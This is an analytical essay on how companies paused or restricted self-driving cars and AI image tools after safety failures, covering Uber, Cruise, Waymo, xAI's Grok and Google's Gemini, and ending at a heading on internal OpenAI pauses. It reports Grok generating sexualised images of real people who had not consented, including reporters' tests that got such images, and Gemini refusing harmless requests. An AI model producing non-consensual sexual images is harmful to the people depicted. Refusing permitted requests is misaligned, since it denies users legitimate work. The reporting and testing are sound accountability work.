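At about ten at night on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Fortune (2019) reported that the employee at the wheel was watching a video on a phone. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and so failed to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Once the software identified the danger, a one-second delay that Uber had added to prevent false alarms postponed braking. The investigators' *Vehicle Automation Report* records that the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking was not active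 at the time.

Uber stopped its tests the next day in all four of its test areas (Phoenix, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto). On 26 March, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended its permission to test in the state. The suspension had no immediate effect because Uber had already stopped, but it meant that Uber could no longer decide alone when to resume testing there. Uber never asked to resume. It closed its Arizona operation in May and prepared to restart in Pennsylvania, so Arizona never assessed Uber's fixes.

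Arizona would have had little information for judging a pause by Uber. State officials told investigators that they had collected no safety information from the companies testing there, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The NTSB learned of 37 crashes and incidents before the fatal crash that involved Uber's cars in self-driving mode, most of them minor.

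Uber reviewed its own safety practices, commissioned an outside review from the law firm LeClairRyan, and hired Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, as an adviser. In November 2018 it published a safety report organised around five principles, including that its cars should be "fail-safe" and "trustworthy", but no test could show that a car wasn't trustworthy. In 2019 Uber published an outline safety case, which broke such principles down into narrower claims but didn't include the evidence for them.

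On 20 December 2018, Uber resumed self-driving tests in Pittsburgh with Pennsylvania's authorisation. The cars ran only on weekdays and in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour, with two employees in the front seats. Uber had cut the crew from two to one less than five months before the crash, so returning to two reversed a decision that had probably contributed to it.

These limits made the tests much safer. A car at 25 miles an hour has about 40% of the kinetic energy it has at 39, the speed of the car that hit Herzberg. But the limits also excluded the conditions in which the software had failed. Even after months of accident-free driving on slow streets in daylight, outsiders would know little about whether a car could now recognise someone crossing a faster road at night.

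Uber produced better evidence by rerunning the crash with its new software. It told the NTSB that the software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This test addressed the actual failure, as Alaska's bolt inspections did. But Uber ran the test itself and knew the correct answer in advance, and engineers can adjust software to handle one recorded case without improving it much on others.

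Pittsburgh's mayor, Bill Peduto, had said in May that he wanted the federal investigation finished before Uber returned, but Uber returned eleven months before the NTSB finished it. The investigators mainly blamed the distracted employee and named Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing cause. They approved of Uber's decision to make Volvo's emergency braking available again. But they judged that Uber's closer supervision of test drivers and planned safety management system only began to address the deficiencies behind the crash, and they recommended that Uber complete the system. The NTSB (2019) also asked NHTSA to make developers' voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory and to evaluate them.

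Uber restarted testing before it had finished its repairs. This was defensible only because the cars were limited to 25 miles an hour and had two people watching. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020, before the unit had carried passengers without an employee on board.

### What Cruise left unsaid

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. According to Cruise, the car's software wrongly classified this as a side collision, so the car pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her, instead of staying where it was. She survived with critical injuries.

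Cruise called the first impact unavoidable, but the car's second movement, with a person underneath it, was the car's own error. A human driver who knew someone was there would be very unlikely to have made that error, so it was what a regulator most needed to know about.

By the next morning, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to the programmer Dan Luu's notes on the later investigation. They planned to disclose it by showing officials the full video. But transmission problems kept some regulators from seeing the end of the video, and Cruise's staff "did not verbally point out these facts", according to investigators quoted in ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. The company also kept giving journalists and the public an incomplete account.

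The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said it had seen only the footage up to the first stop. It learned of the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full recording on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had shown the DMV the whole video, and Fortune (2024) reported that the company had at first believed this.

A company can get away with an omission like this when a lie would be too risky. The regulator in Milgrom's model assumes the worst about anything a company leaves out, but it first has to notice that something is missing, and a video that ends with the car stopped looks complete. Cruise's staff could also tell themselves that they had hidden nothing, because they had played the video. The omission hurt Cruise later, when the DMV learned the rest from someone else and had to wonder which other recordings ended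 early.

In the days after the first meeting, any of 100 people could have phoned the DMV and described the dragging in a sentence. Even if the bad connection was an accident and regulators should have asked for the file, that would excuse only the first hour of that meeting.

### A national pause two days after the suspension

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate driverless cars. Its reasons included that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise could still test cars in the state with an employee at the wheel.

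Two days later Cruise paused driverless operations in every other city where it ran them, including Phoenix, Houston and Austin. No order required this, so the pause was voluntary, though like the MD-11 groundings it followed outside pressure. The pause made sense for safety because the cars in Texas and Arizona ran the same software as the car in San Francisco.

In its announcement, Cruise described the pause as a proactive step to rebuild public trust. It said that no new incident had prompted the pause and that it would examine its processes, systems and tools. Outsiders could not learn from the announcement what was wrong with the cars or what would allow them to return to service.

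Cruise disclosed the fault in early November, in a recall of 950 vehicles. The filing described the software that chose a car's response after a collision, and a new version that would keep the car stationary in a crash like the one in October. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had one such crash in about five million driverless miles, which is compatible with that estimate but far too few miles to confirm it. The public learned more about the danger from this filing, which federal law required, than from anything Cruise had volunteered.

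On 14 November Cruise also stopped supervised and manual driving, which involved about 70 cars. This widened the halt but added little safety, because a car with a person steering it is an ordinary car, and the software in control when the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian was already off the road or under supervision. Cruise also gave up little by stopping these cars, and would have given up just as little if it had fixed nothing, so by Spence's reasoning the step gave outsiders almost no information. The best case for it is that Cruise had begun to doubt its safety procedures in general, including those for test drivers, and wanted to review them all before anyone drove again.

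Within weeks, the chief executive resigned and Cruise dismissed nine other leaders. It also cut 24% of its workforce, according to CBT News. These measures were expensive and hard to reverse, but they were a response to how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and outsiders could not tell from them whether the cars were safer.

### The review that Cruise paid for

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to examine the crash. The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former staff and read more than 200,000 documents. Exponent confirmed that the software had misidentified the type of collision, which triggered the move to the side of the road.

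Cruise published the lawyers' findings on 25 January 2024. They blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. They also found "a fundamental misapprehension" of the company's obligations to the public, as quoted in OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) noted that Cruise had paid for the report and that GM hoped the admission would help get its cars back on the road.

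Cruise gave up less than it seems by releasing this unflattering report, which it had paid for, because it would soon have had to hand the report over anyway. On 12 January an administrative law judge at the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in driverless cars, had directed Cruise to attach it to a settlement motion due on 30 January, five days after Cruise published it. Most of the people the report criticised had left, which also made it easier for their successors to accept.

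The review's scope and limited access to witnesses restricted what it could establish. According to Luu's notes, the lawyers interviewed no regulators or other public officials, so they heard from only one side of the meetings at the centre of the dispute. Some employees were also unavailable, partly because Cruise had laid them off, and the lawyers' mandate did not cover the safety of the cars or of Cruise's operations.

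The law firm working for Cruise concluded in January that the evidence did not establish that the company's leaders or staff had intended to deceive regulators in the briefings the day after the crash. Ten months later Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Unlike the law firm, the prosecutors could threaten a charge. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because the law firm's conclusion covered the briefings, while the admission was about a written crash report to NHTSA that left out the dragging. Still, anyone who thought the January report had settled whether Cruise was honest would have had to reconsider in November.

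Reviews by paid outsiders still have value. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers read internal messages that no journalist or state official had seen, and the public learned from their review how many people had known about the dragging, and when. Such reviews are good for establishing facts inside a company but less reliable on intent, because a finding of intent could expose the client to prosecution.

### Penalties smaller than a day's spending

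Fortune reported in January 2024 that Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million from the utilities commission and had offered $75,000. It settled for $112,500. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and to report more to the agency on its operations for at least two years. In November it paid another $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors filed a charge but would drop it if the company kept to the terms for three years.

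The three penalties came to about $2.1 million. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, or over $3 million a day. A fine of that size would not deter a company from withholding an embarrassing fact from a regulator. The suspension did hurt Cruise, because it shut the company's most important market and had no fixed end.

### A staged return that never reached passengers

Cruise began to return in April 2024, with people driving its cars in Phoenix to gather road data. In May it let the software drive there with an employee at the wheel, and over the summer it extended supervised driving to Dallas and Houston. In the autumn it returned to the Bay Area with a handful of cars. Cruise used its own safety requirements to decide when to take each step, so outsiders could see where it was driving but couldn't tell whether it had met the standard for driving there.

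Even with published thresholds, these stages could not have shown that the October fault was gone. If a failure happens once every 10 million miles, a fleet must drive about 30 million miles without one before observers can be 95% confident that the rate has improved. That is about six times the driverless miles Cruise had driven in its history. For a fault this rare, the evidence has to come from simulation and closed-track tests, where engineers can stage the same collision hundreds of times. Driving on public roads is a good check for frequent faults, such as needless hard braking, including any introduced by new software.

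On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, which never carried the public in a driverless car again. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. It moved the engineers to driver assistance for its own cars.

It is hard to say how far the concealment caused Cruise's closure, though it more clearly explains the suspension. Cruise lost 14 months because of it, during which Waymo grew to more than 150,000 paid rides a week. If Cruise had told the DMV everything on 3 October, it might have lost only a few weeks. But Ford and Volkswagen had closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without any scandal, because they no longer wanted to pay for it. GM might have reached the same decision about a more candid Cruise, only later.

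### Waymo keeps driving past the school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped for these buses but drove on too soon. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cause was a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars are programmed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and after the release some calculated that they were in the bus's way and should move.

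NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a news report that a Waymo in Atlanta had driven around a school bus near students who were getting off. Waymo's engineers wrote a fix that month and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November, the company also wrote to Austin's school district about the updates. The district replied on 20 November that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

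The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving in the city from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Those hours make up about a third of the day and include both rush hours. Four days later, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had stopped as requested or planned to (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025), but the agency did not order it to stop.

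Waymo refused. According to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025), the district's police chief said that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment". On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles, and ABC7 News' *Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas* (2025) confirmed that they would stay on the road. All of them already had the new software, so the recall put the defect and the repair on public record without changing anything in the cars.

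On the evidence available on 20 November, the refusal was reasonable. Waymo had found a specific cause and corrected it, nobody had been hurt, and the five later violations could have involved cars still waiting for the update. If so, Waymo had reassured the district too early, but the repair hadn't failed. The company also believed its updated cars handled buses better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Riders who couldn't get a Waymo would mostly travel in cars with human drivers.

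Further violations over the next two months undermined that defence. The Austin school district had counted 24 by the middle of January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026), and it repeated its request. It had recorded 19 in roughly the first 13 weeks of the school year, or about three every two weeks, and then five in about five weeks of term, allowing for holidays. The numbers are too small to measure the change well, but there would have been no new violations if the repair had removed the problem.

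One of the January cases shows that a correct repair can be insufficient. On January 12, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and queried a human assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The November update addressed cars that drove on to avoid blocking the bus, but it could not correct a person who misread the scene. Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, Education Week (2026) reported. If any of them happened before the August release, that release cannot have been the only cause of the violations.

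Waymo's best argument comes from the same incident, because five of the six vehicles that passed the bus while it was loading children had human drivers. But a single morning stop can't establish a rate. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses. The filing refers to those rates but doesn't include the numbers. If Waymo had published them, the district could have checked the company's risk assessment instead of only disagreeing with it.

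In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether Waymo's update had been an adequate repair. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The lack of citations may reflect a real improvement, but police don't issue one for every violation, and schools were closed for the summer for part of that time. The total number of incidents is confidential in NHTSA's filing, according to the blog Bot Mutiny.

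### Three freeway restrictions in eight months

Waymo was much quicker to restrict its service in 2026, when the danger was to its own passengers or to road crews. On 20 April an empty Waymo detected a flooded road ahead and slowed but still drove into it. That day the company barred its cars from times and places with a high risk of floods on faster roads, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA accepted this as an interim measure but told the company to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

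The same month, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, "until the root causes could be identified and appropriately addressed" (Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)). It began installing new software on 16 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, 37 days after the second restriction started.

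The condition in May was better than BOAC's for the Comet because it required Waymo to find the cause, not just complete a list of repairs. But a committee inside Waymo decided when the company had met it. Eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. According to Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026), Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the risk, without a halt. On 9 November, three of its cars entered another closed section.

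The DMV then barred Waymo from California's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". It also cited a car that had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. The order became public on 17 November. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo had by then also halted freeway trips in its other three freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, to "evaluate our performance". Potter noted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this went further than California required. As with Cruise in 2023, the same software was at fault everywhere, so the wider halt made sense whatever prompted it.

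| Problem | What Waymo restricted | Condition for ending the restriction | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Nothing | None | More violations; a new NHTSA inquiry |
| Flooded roads, April 2026 | Times and places with a high flood risk | A final remedy, still in development in May | NHTSA required an amended report |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix, April 2026 | Freeway driving | Better handling of planned closures | Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area |
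| Construction zones, May 2026 | Freeway driving | Root causes found and addressed | Eleven more incidents from October |
| Closed lanes, November 2026 | All US freeway driving | In California, proof of effective correction that satisfies the DMV | Remedy unfinished in late November |

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents that autumn. On 19 November it filed a recall for them, covering 4,488 vehicles according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The April flood recall had covered 3,791, so the fleet had grown by about 18% in seven months of repeated recalls. Waymo had kept its cars on city streets throughout, which is consistent with where the fault lay, but the fleet's growth meant any fault left in the software would reach more cars.

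A slower return in June might have caught the problem. The whole freeway fleet had eight incidents in 37 days, or one every four or five days. With only a tenth of those cars back on freeways, an incident would come about every 46 days, and Waymo would have had to wait about four and a half months for a 95% chance of seeing one. A smaller first stage exposes fewer people but takes longer to reveal a fault, so a company that widens the service after two weeks without an incident has learned very little. Waymo could have shortened the wait by deliberately sending its supervised cars to construction zones.

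### When is a software fix enough without a pause?

Austin's request and the freeway incidents suggest that a company can reasonably keep driving while it installs a repair if it has reproduced the failure and knows its cause, another failure is unlikely to kill anyone, and people outside the company would soon notice if the repair hadn't worked. The company should also say in advance what would make it stop.

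Austin met the third condition better than almost any other setting. The buses carry cameras, and the district counted violations itself. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect over 51 days, so if the update had done nothing, there would have been only about a 4% chance of two weeks of normal school traffic without a citation. Waymo could have told the district in November that it would keep driving but would stop during bus hours if an updated car passed a bus again. Outsiders would have had a clear test within weeks, and the violation that a bus camera filmed in December would have required Waymo to stop during those hours.

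People can honestly disagree about the second condition. No Waymo hit a child getting on or off a bus, and the cars' pedestrian sensors kept working as they passed the buses. But school bus laws exist because children step out from where drivers can't see them. In January, a Waymo near a school in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a parked car, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported the collision to NHTSA the same day. The collision shows that a car with working sensors can still hit a child, but it apparently didn't involve a bus, so it doesn't show that the bus defect was dangerous.

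Waymo could also have chosen a partial halt. It had responded to floods by avoiding particular roads at particular times. School buses are more predictable than floods, and a district can supply their routes and hours. Waymo worked with the district that December to test its software on real buses. If it had kept its cars off streets with active school bus stops for a few weeks, it would have lost much less than a third of the day's business and protected children while it checked whether its update worked.

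A second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November comes closer to justifying a repair without a halt. One of its cars had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, then was in a collision when something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo finished the update on 6 November, before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The cause is specific and the situation is rare, but because it is rare, it may be a long time before anyone outside Waymo can tell whether the repair worked.

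### Who checked, and whether honesty or engineering decided the outcome

| Review | Who commissioned it | What the public received | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeClairRyan on Uber, 2018 | Uber | A summary, with Uber's safety report | Uber chose the reviewer and the timing |
| NTSB on Uber, 2019 | No company; a federal agency | Full report and supporting documents | Finished 11 months after Uber's return |
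| Quinn Emanuel on Cruise, 2024 | Cruise | The report, which a judge had also required | Interviewed no regulators; did not assess safety |
| Exponent on Cruise, 2024 | Cruise | Technical findings, with the lawyers' report | Examined one crash |
| Waymo's Safety Board, 2025 and 2026 | Waymo | Dates and decisions in recall filings | Data behind the decisions unpublished |
| NHTSA on Waymo's school-bus repair, from 2026 | No company; a federal agency | The opening document, with some counts withheld | Unfinished |

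The reviews that companies commissioned came out while regulators or the public were still deciding whether to trust the companies, but the NTSB's review came out too late to affect Uber's return. This speed is an advantage of commissioned reviews, because an outsider who has to form a view within months will often have nothing else to go on. That outsider should look at what the company asked the reviewers to examine. Cruise asked a law firm about its honesty and an engineering firm about one crash. Nobody published an outside judgement on whether its driverless service as a whole was safe enough to resume.

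Cruise's dishonesty did the most damage at the start. Its engineers had a remedy for the dragging within five weeks, faster than Waymo has solved closed lanes. But Cruise remained shut out of driverless service in California, because a regulator that has caught a company leaving out the worst fact can't rely on its account of the repair. Waymo has been much more forthcoming in its filings. It lists its failures by date, including restrictions that hadn't worked, and the DMV's complaint in November was about what the cars did, not what the company had said.

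That candour didn't spare Waymo a ban, nor should it have, but it probably made the ban narrower. The DMV removed Waymo from freeways and let it continue on city streets, whereas it had stopped all of Cruise's driverless cars in the state. The difference in injuries may explain as much, since a Cruise car had dragged a woman underneath it and Waymo's freeway incidents had hurt nobody. Waymo has to satisfy the DMV that its correction works before it can return to California's freeways. An honest description of the correction will not be enough, because two earlier repairs didn't last.

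## Grok's image tools, 2026: a restriction that outsiders could test

In January 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI restricted the image tools of its chatbot, Grok. Anyone with an account could check the restriction in minutes by asking for a picture, whereas outsiders who want to judge a robotaxi repair may have to wait until a car meets another school bus or closed lane.

Grok has a public account on X, the social network xAI owns. A user can reply to someone's photo there and ask Grok to alter it, and the result appears in public. Grok also has its own app and website, where results stay private unless the user shares them. xAI restricted the X account much more tightly than the app and website.

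During December 2025, X users increasingly asked Grok's account to undress people in photos. A request like "put her in a bikini" worked without any trick to get past a safeguard, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the Paris research group AI Forensics. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and demand rose sharply.

### How many images?

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports these totals, which came from an analytics company that collects posts on X. Conger and her colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked some by hand. They estimated conservatively that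 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. Its model classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, from which the group estimated a total of about three million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sampling error on that total is only about 30,000 either way. The two estimates differ mostly because the CCDH included men and children and counted anyone in swimwear or underwear.

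The CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which implies about 23,000 in all. An estimate based on so few cases is less precise, and the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

Musk had sued the CCDH in 2023 over earlier research, so it was not a neutral party. But a separate count by the researcher Genevieve Oh produced a similar result. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that she found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day. That is about 160,000 a day, compared with the 200,000 a day that Conger and colleagues estimated. None of these counts measured consent, so nobody knows how many of the images showed real people who had not agreed to them.

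### Two restrictions in a week

On 8 January X limited image creation by the Grok account to paying users. AI Forensics found that these users had made 22% of the images before the change and nearly all of them afterwards. If they kept requesting images at the same rate, the total would have fallen by about 78%, but anyone willing to pay could still generate an image of a stranger undressed. The app and website worked as before. Since August 2025 the website had offered a "Spicy Mode" for adult content, including full nudity.

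This first step is weak evidence that xAI meant to stop the abuse, because it may have earned the company money by selling subscriptions.

On 14 January X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users, and that it would stop users on X from generating such images in countries "where it's illegal". This second step probably did lose the company some engagement. X's head of product had said on 6 January that a surge of traffic had brought the highest engagement in its history, though he didn't mention the images.

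Both steps were legally voluntary, but X took them under heavy pressure. The British regulator Ofcom had contacted the company on 5 January, and by 12 January Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok altogether. X did not explain in its announcement why Grok had made the images or under what conditions it would lift the restrictions.

### What the testers found

On X itself, the restrictions largely worked. AI Forensics had found people in minimal attire in 53% of a sample of 20,000 Grok images from the week ending 1 January. By 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%. Limiting the tool to paying users would reduce the number of images, but it would reduce the sexualised share only if those users wanted different pictures from everyone else. X had therefore probably begun changing what Grok would produce before it announced the change.

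But the new rule was narrow. Conger and colleagues found that the account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were also still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* describes how reporters with free accounts in Britain and the United States could still remove clothing from pictures of two men on Grok's website. In Britain the app prompted for a year of birth and then made the image. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* says a reporter for The Verge got similar results with photos of himself on the app, the website and even the chatbot interface within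 X.

Nine Reuters reporters submitted clothed photos of themselves and each other to Grok, and told it that the person pictured had not agreed. Reuters designed the test this way because a defender of xAI could otherwise say that Grok did nothing wrong, since a tester who uploads his own photo has consented to the result. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person.

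Reuters then asked the companies for comment and ran a second batch of prompts on 27 and 28 January. Grok complied with 29 of 43, or 67%, compared with 82% before. Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed anything. The drop isn't enough to show that it had, because a difference that large would appear by chance at least one time in ten if nothing had changed.

The reporters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. This comparison is the most damaging part of the test because it rules out the excuse that nobody knew how to block such requests.

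Problems continued after the first wave of tests. In April, NBC News found dozens of AI-generated sexualised images of real women that users had posted to X in the previous month. Two months later, reporters found explicit images of famous women on Grok's website, according to WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026). The images became unavailable after the reporters contacted the companies. Some may have predated the January restrictions, so they are weaker evidence of what Grok would still generate than the result of a new prompt. The removals show that the companies could act on images reported to them, but not that they were finding others themselves.

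### A true statement with a gap in it

X had promised to restrict only Grok on X, so the tests on the website did not prove its announcement false. But a reader who skimmed the announcement would probably have thought that Grok had stopped undressing people, and the tests showed within days that it had not.

A spokesperson for X told WIRED that they understood that the country limits also covered the app and website. WIRED's results in Britain appear inconsistent with that. X could still have argued that it had kept its promise, which was to block images only where they were illegal. Sharing an intimate image of someone without consent was already an offence in Britain, but creating one became an offence only on 6 February. To test such a limit, an outsider needs to know the local law and how the company interprets it.

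### What regulators could reach

xAI's restrictions were weakest where regulators had the least power. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that Britain's Online Safety Act covers images that users share with each other or find through a search, so it could not investigate illegal images that someone made privately with the standalone Grok. AI Forensics noted a similar gap in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which applied to X but not to Grok's own app and website. A company that cared only about the regulators would have restricted Grok in just this pattern. But a company that cared about the victims might also have started with X, where strangers could see the pictures.

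Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok entirely, so they could set conditions for its return. Malaysia's regulator demanded effective safeguards and restored access on 23 January, after X said it had introduced them. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after X sent a letter describing its measures, but reserved the right to block Grok again if the violations recurred. Both governments relied at least partly on the company's own account.

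Four days after Malaysia lifted its block on Grok, the Reuters reporters began their second batch of prompts and got sexualised images two times out of three. They worked from Britain and the United States, so their results don't show what Grok would do for a user in Kuala Lumpur. But either government could have written a list of prompts, had its staff try them from local accounts, and made Grok's return depend on the results.

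Ofcom ran its own tests. After opening a formal investigation of X on 12 January, it announced an audit of X and Grok in which its researchers would use accounts and devices under its control, according to Digital Policy Alert. It also had the legal power to demand internal information. While analysing its evidence, it found that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes access pornography on X meant only for adults. X corrected this at once, though Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

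In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including how users report it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open, with no findings yet and a possible fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January to determine whether X had assessed the risks of Grok before adding it (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of the annual risk reports X had filed by then assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had not decided the case by early December, when a separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools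 took effect.

California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January. Two days later he sent X and xAI a cease-and-desist letter, ordering them to stop generating explicit images of people without consent. His office later told Reuters that the investigation was still under way.

### Google's pause of Gemini's pictures of people, 2024

Google had responded differently to embarrassing AI images two years earlier. In February 2024 users noticed that its chatbot, Gemini, drew historical figures with an implausible mix of races, including German soldiers of the Nazi era. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people, but Gemini continued to answer questions and draw other things.

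The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president in charge, wrote on Google's blog that the company had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. He said Google would improve the function significantly and test it extensively before turning it back on, but he could not promise that it would never produce another offensive picture.

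Raghavan's post explained the cause in much more detail than X's announcement did. His condition for ending the pause was still vague, because only Google could decide whether an improvement was significant. A few days later, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he hoped the function would be back within weeks, but it took six months.

Google brought back pictures of people at the end of August 2024 with a new image model, Imagen 3. They were available first to paying subscribers using English, and Google excluded photorealistic images of identifiable people and any depiction of children. In October it also gave free users the new model, but without pictures of people. Google's paying customers were therefore the first to try a function that had been repaired, whereas X's first restriction had left its paying customers with the original problem.

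Google's case was less serious, because an absurd picture of a soldier does not violate a living person. But Google's restriction was much easier to check. It covered all pictures of people, so one picture of anybody would have shown that it had failed. X's rule depended on what counts as revealing clothing, so testers had to argue about items such as leotards.

### What a prompt can't show

When members of the public test a product, the company can't choose the questions or veto publication, and many people can repeat the test. A hired examiner often lacks these advantages. But public testers see only what the product does when they try it.

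Outside testers often couldn't tell why Grok had failed to produce an image. Some requests got no answer, an error message or a picture of a different person, any of which could come from a safeguard or a malfunction. Reuters received only seven messages that called a request inappropriate. A system that refuses bikinis but allows leotards is probably blocking certain clothes rather than checking for the person's consent, but stronger evidence about causes has to come from inside the company. Vergnolle cites internal documents, first reported by the Washington Post, which suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

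Journalists cannot directly check for the most serious failure, sexual images of children, because possessing one is a crime in Britain even if a computer made it. Reuters did not ask for full nudity either. For these categories the public has to rely on police, regulators and the few organisations that may lawfully handle such material.

Small tests can also miss rare failures, as with Cruise's test drives. If Grok complied with one abusive request in 100, a reporter who tried 43 prompts would have a 65% chance of seeing no failure. In early January, Grok was posting roughly 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. If it received that many abusive requests a day, the same failure rate would produce 2,000 images a day.

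Even a very long run of refusals would be evidence only about the version of Grok running at the time. xAI can make the model or its filters stricter or looser overnight, so someone has to keep repeating the tests. The public could do that with Grok, but it cannot test a pause on work inside a company's own laboratory, such as OpenAI's in July and August 2026.

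## OpenAI's pauses of July and August 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped staff from using one experimental model and later paused some internal security tests and training. Its products stayed on sale. Most of what outsiders know about these pauses comes from OpenAI or from researchers it gave access to.

### Staff lose access to a persistent model

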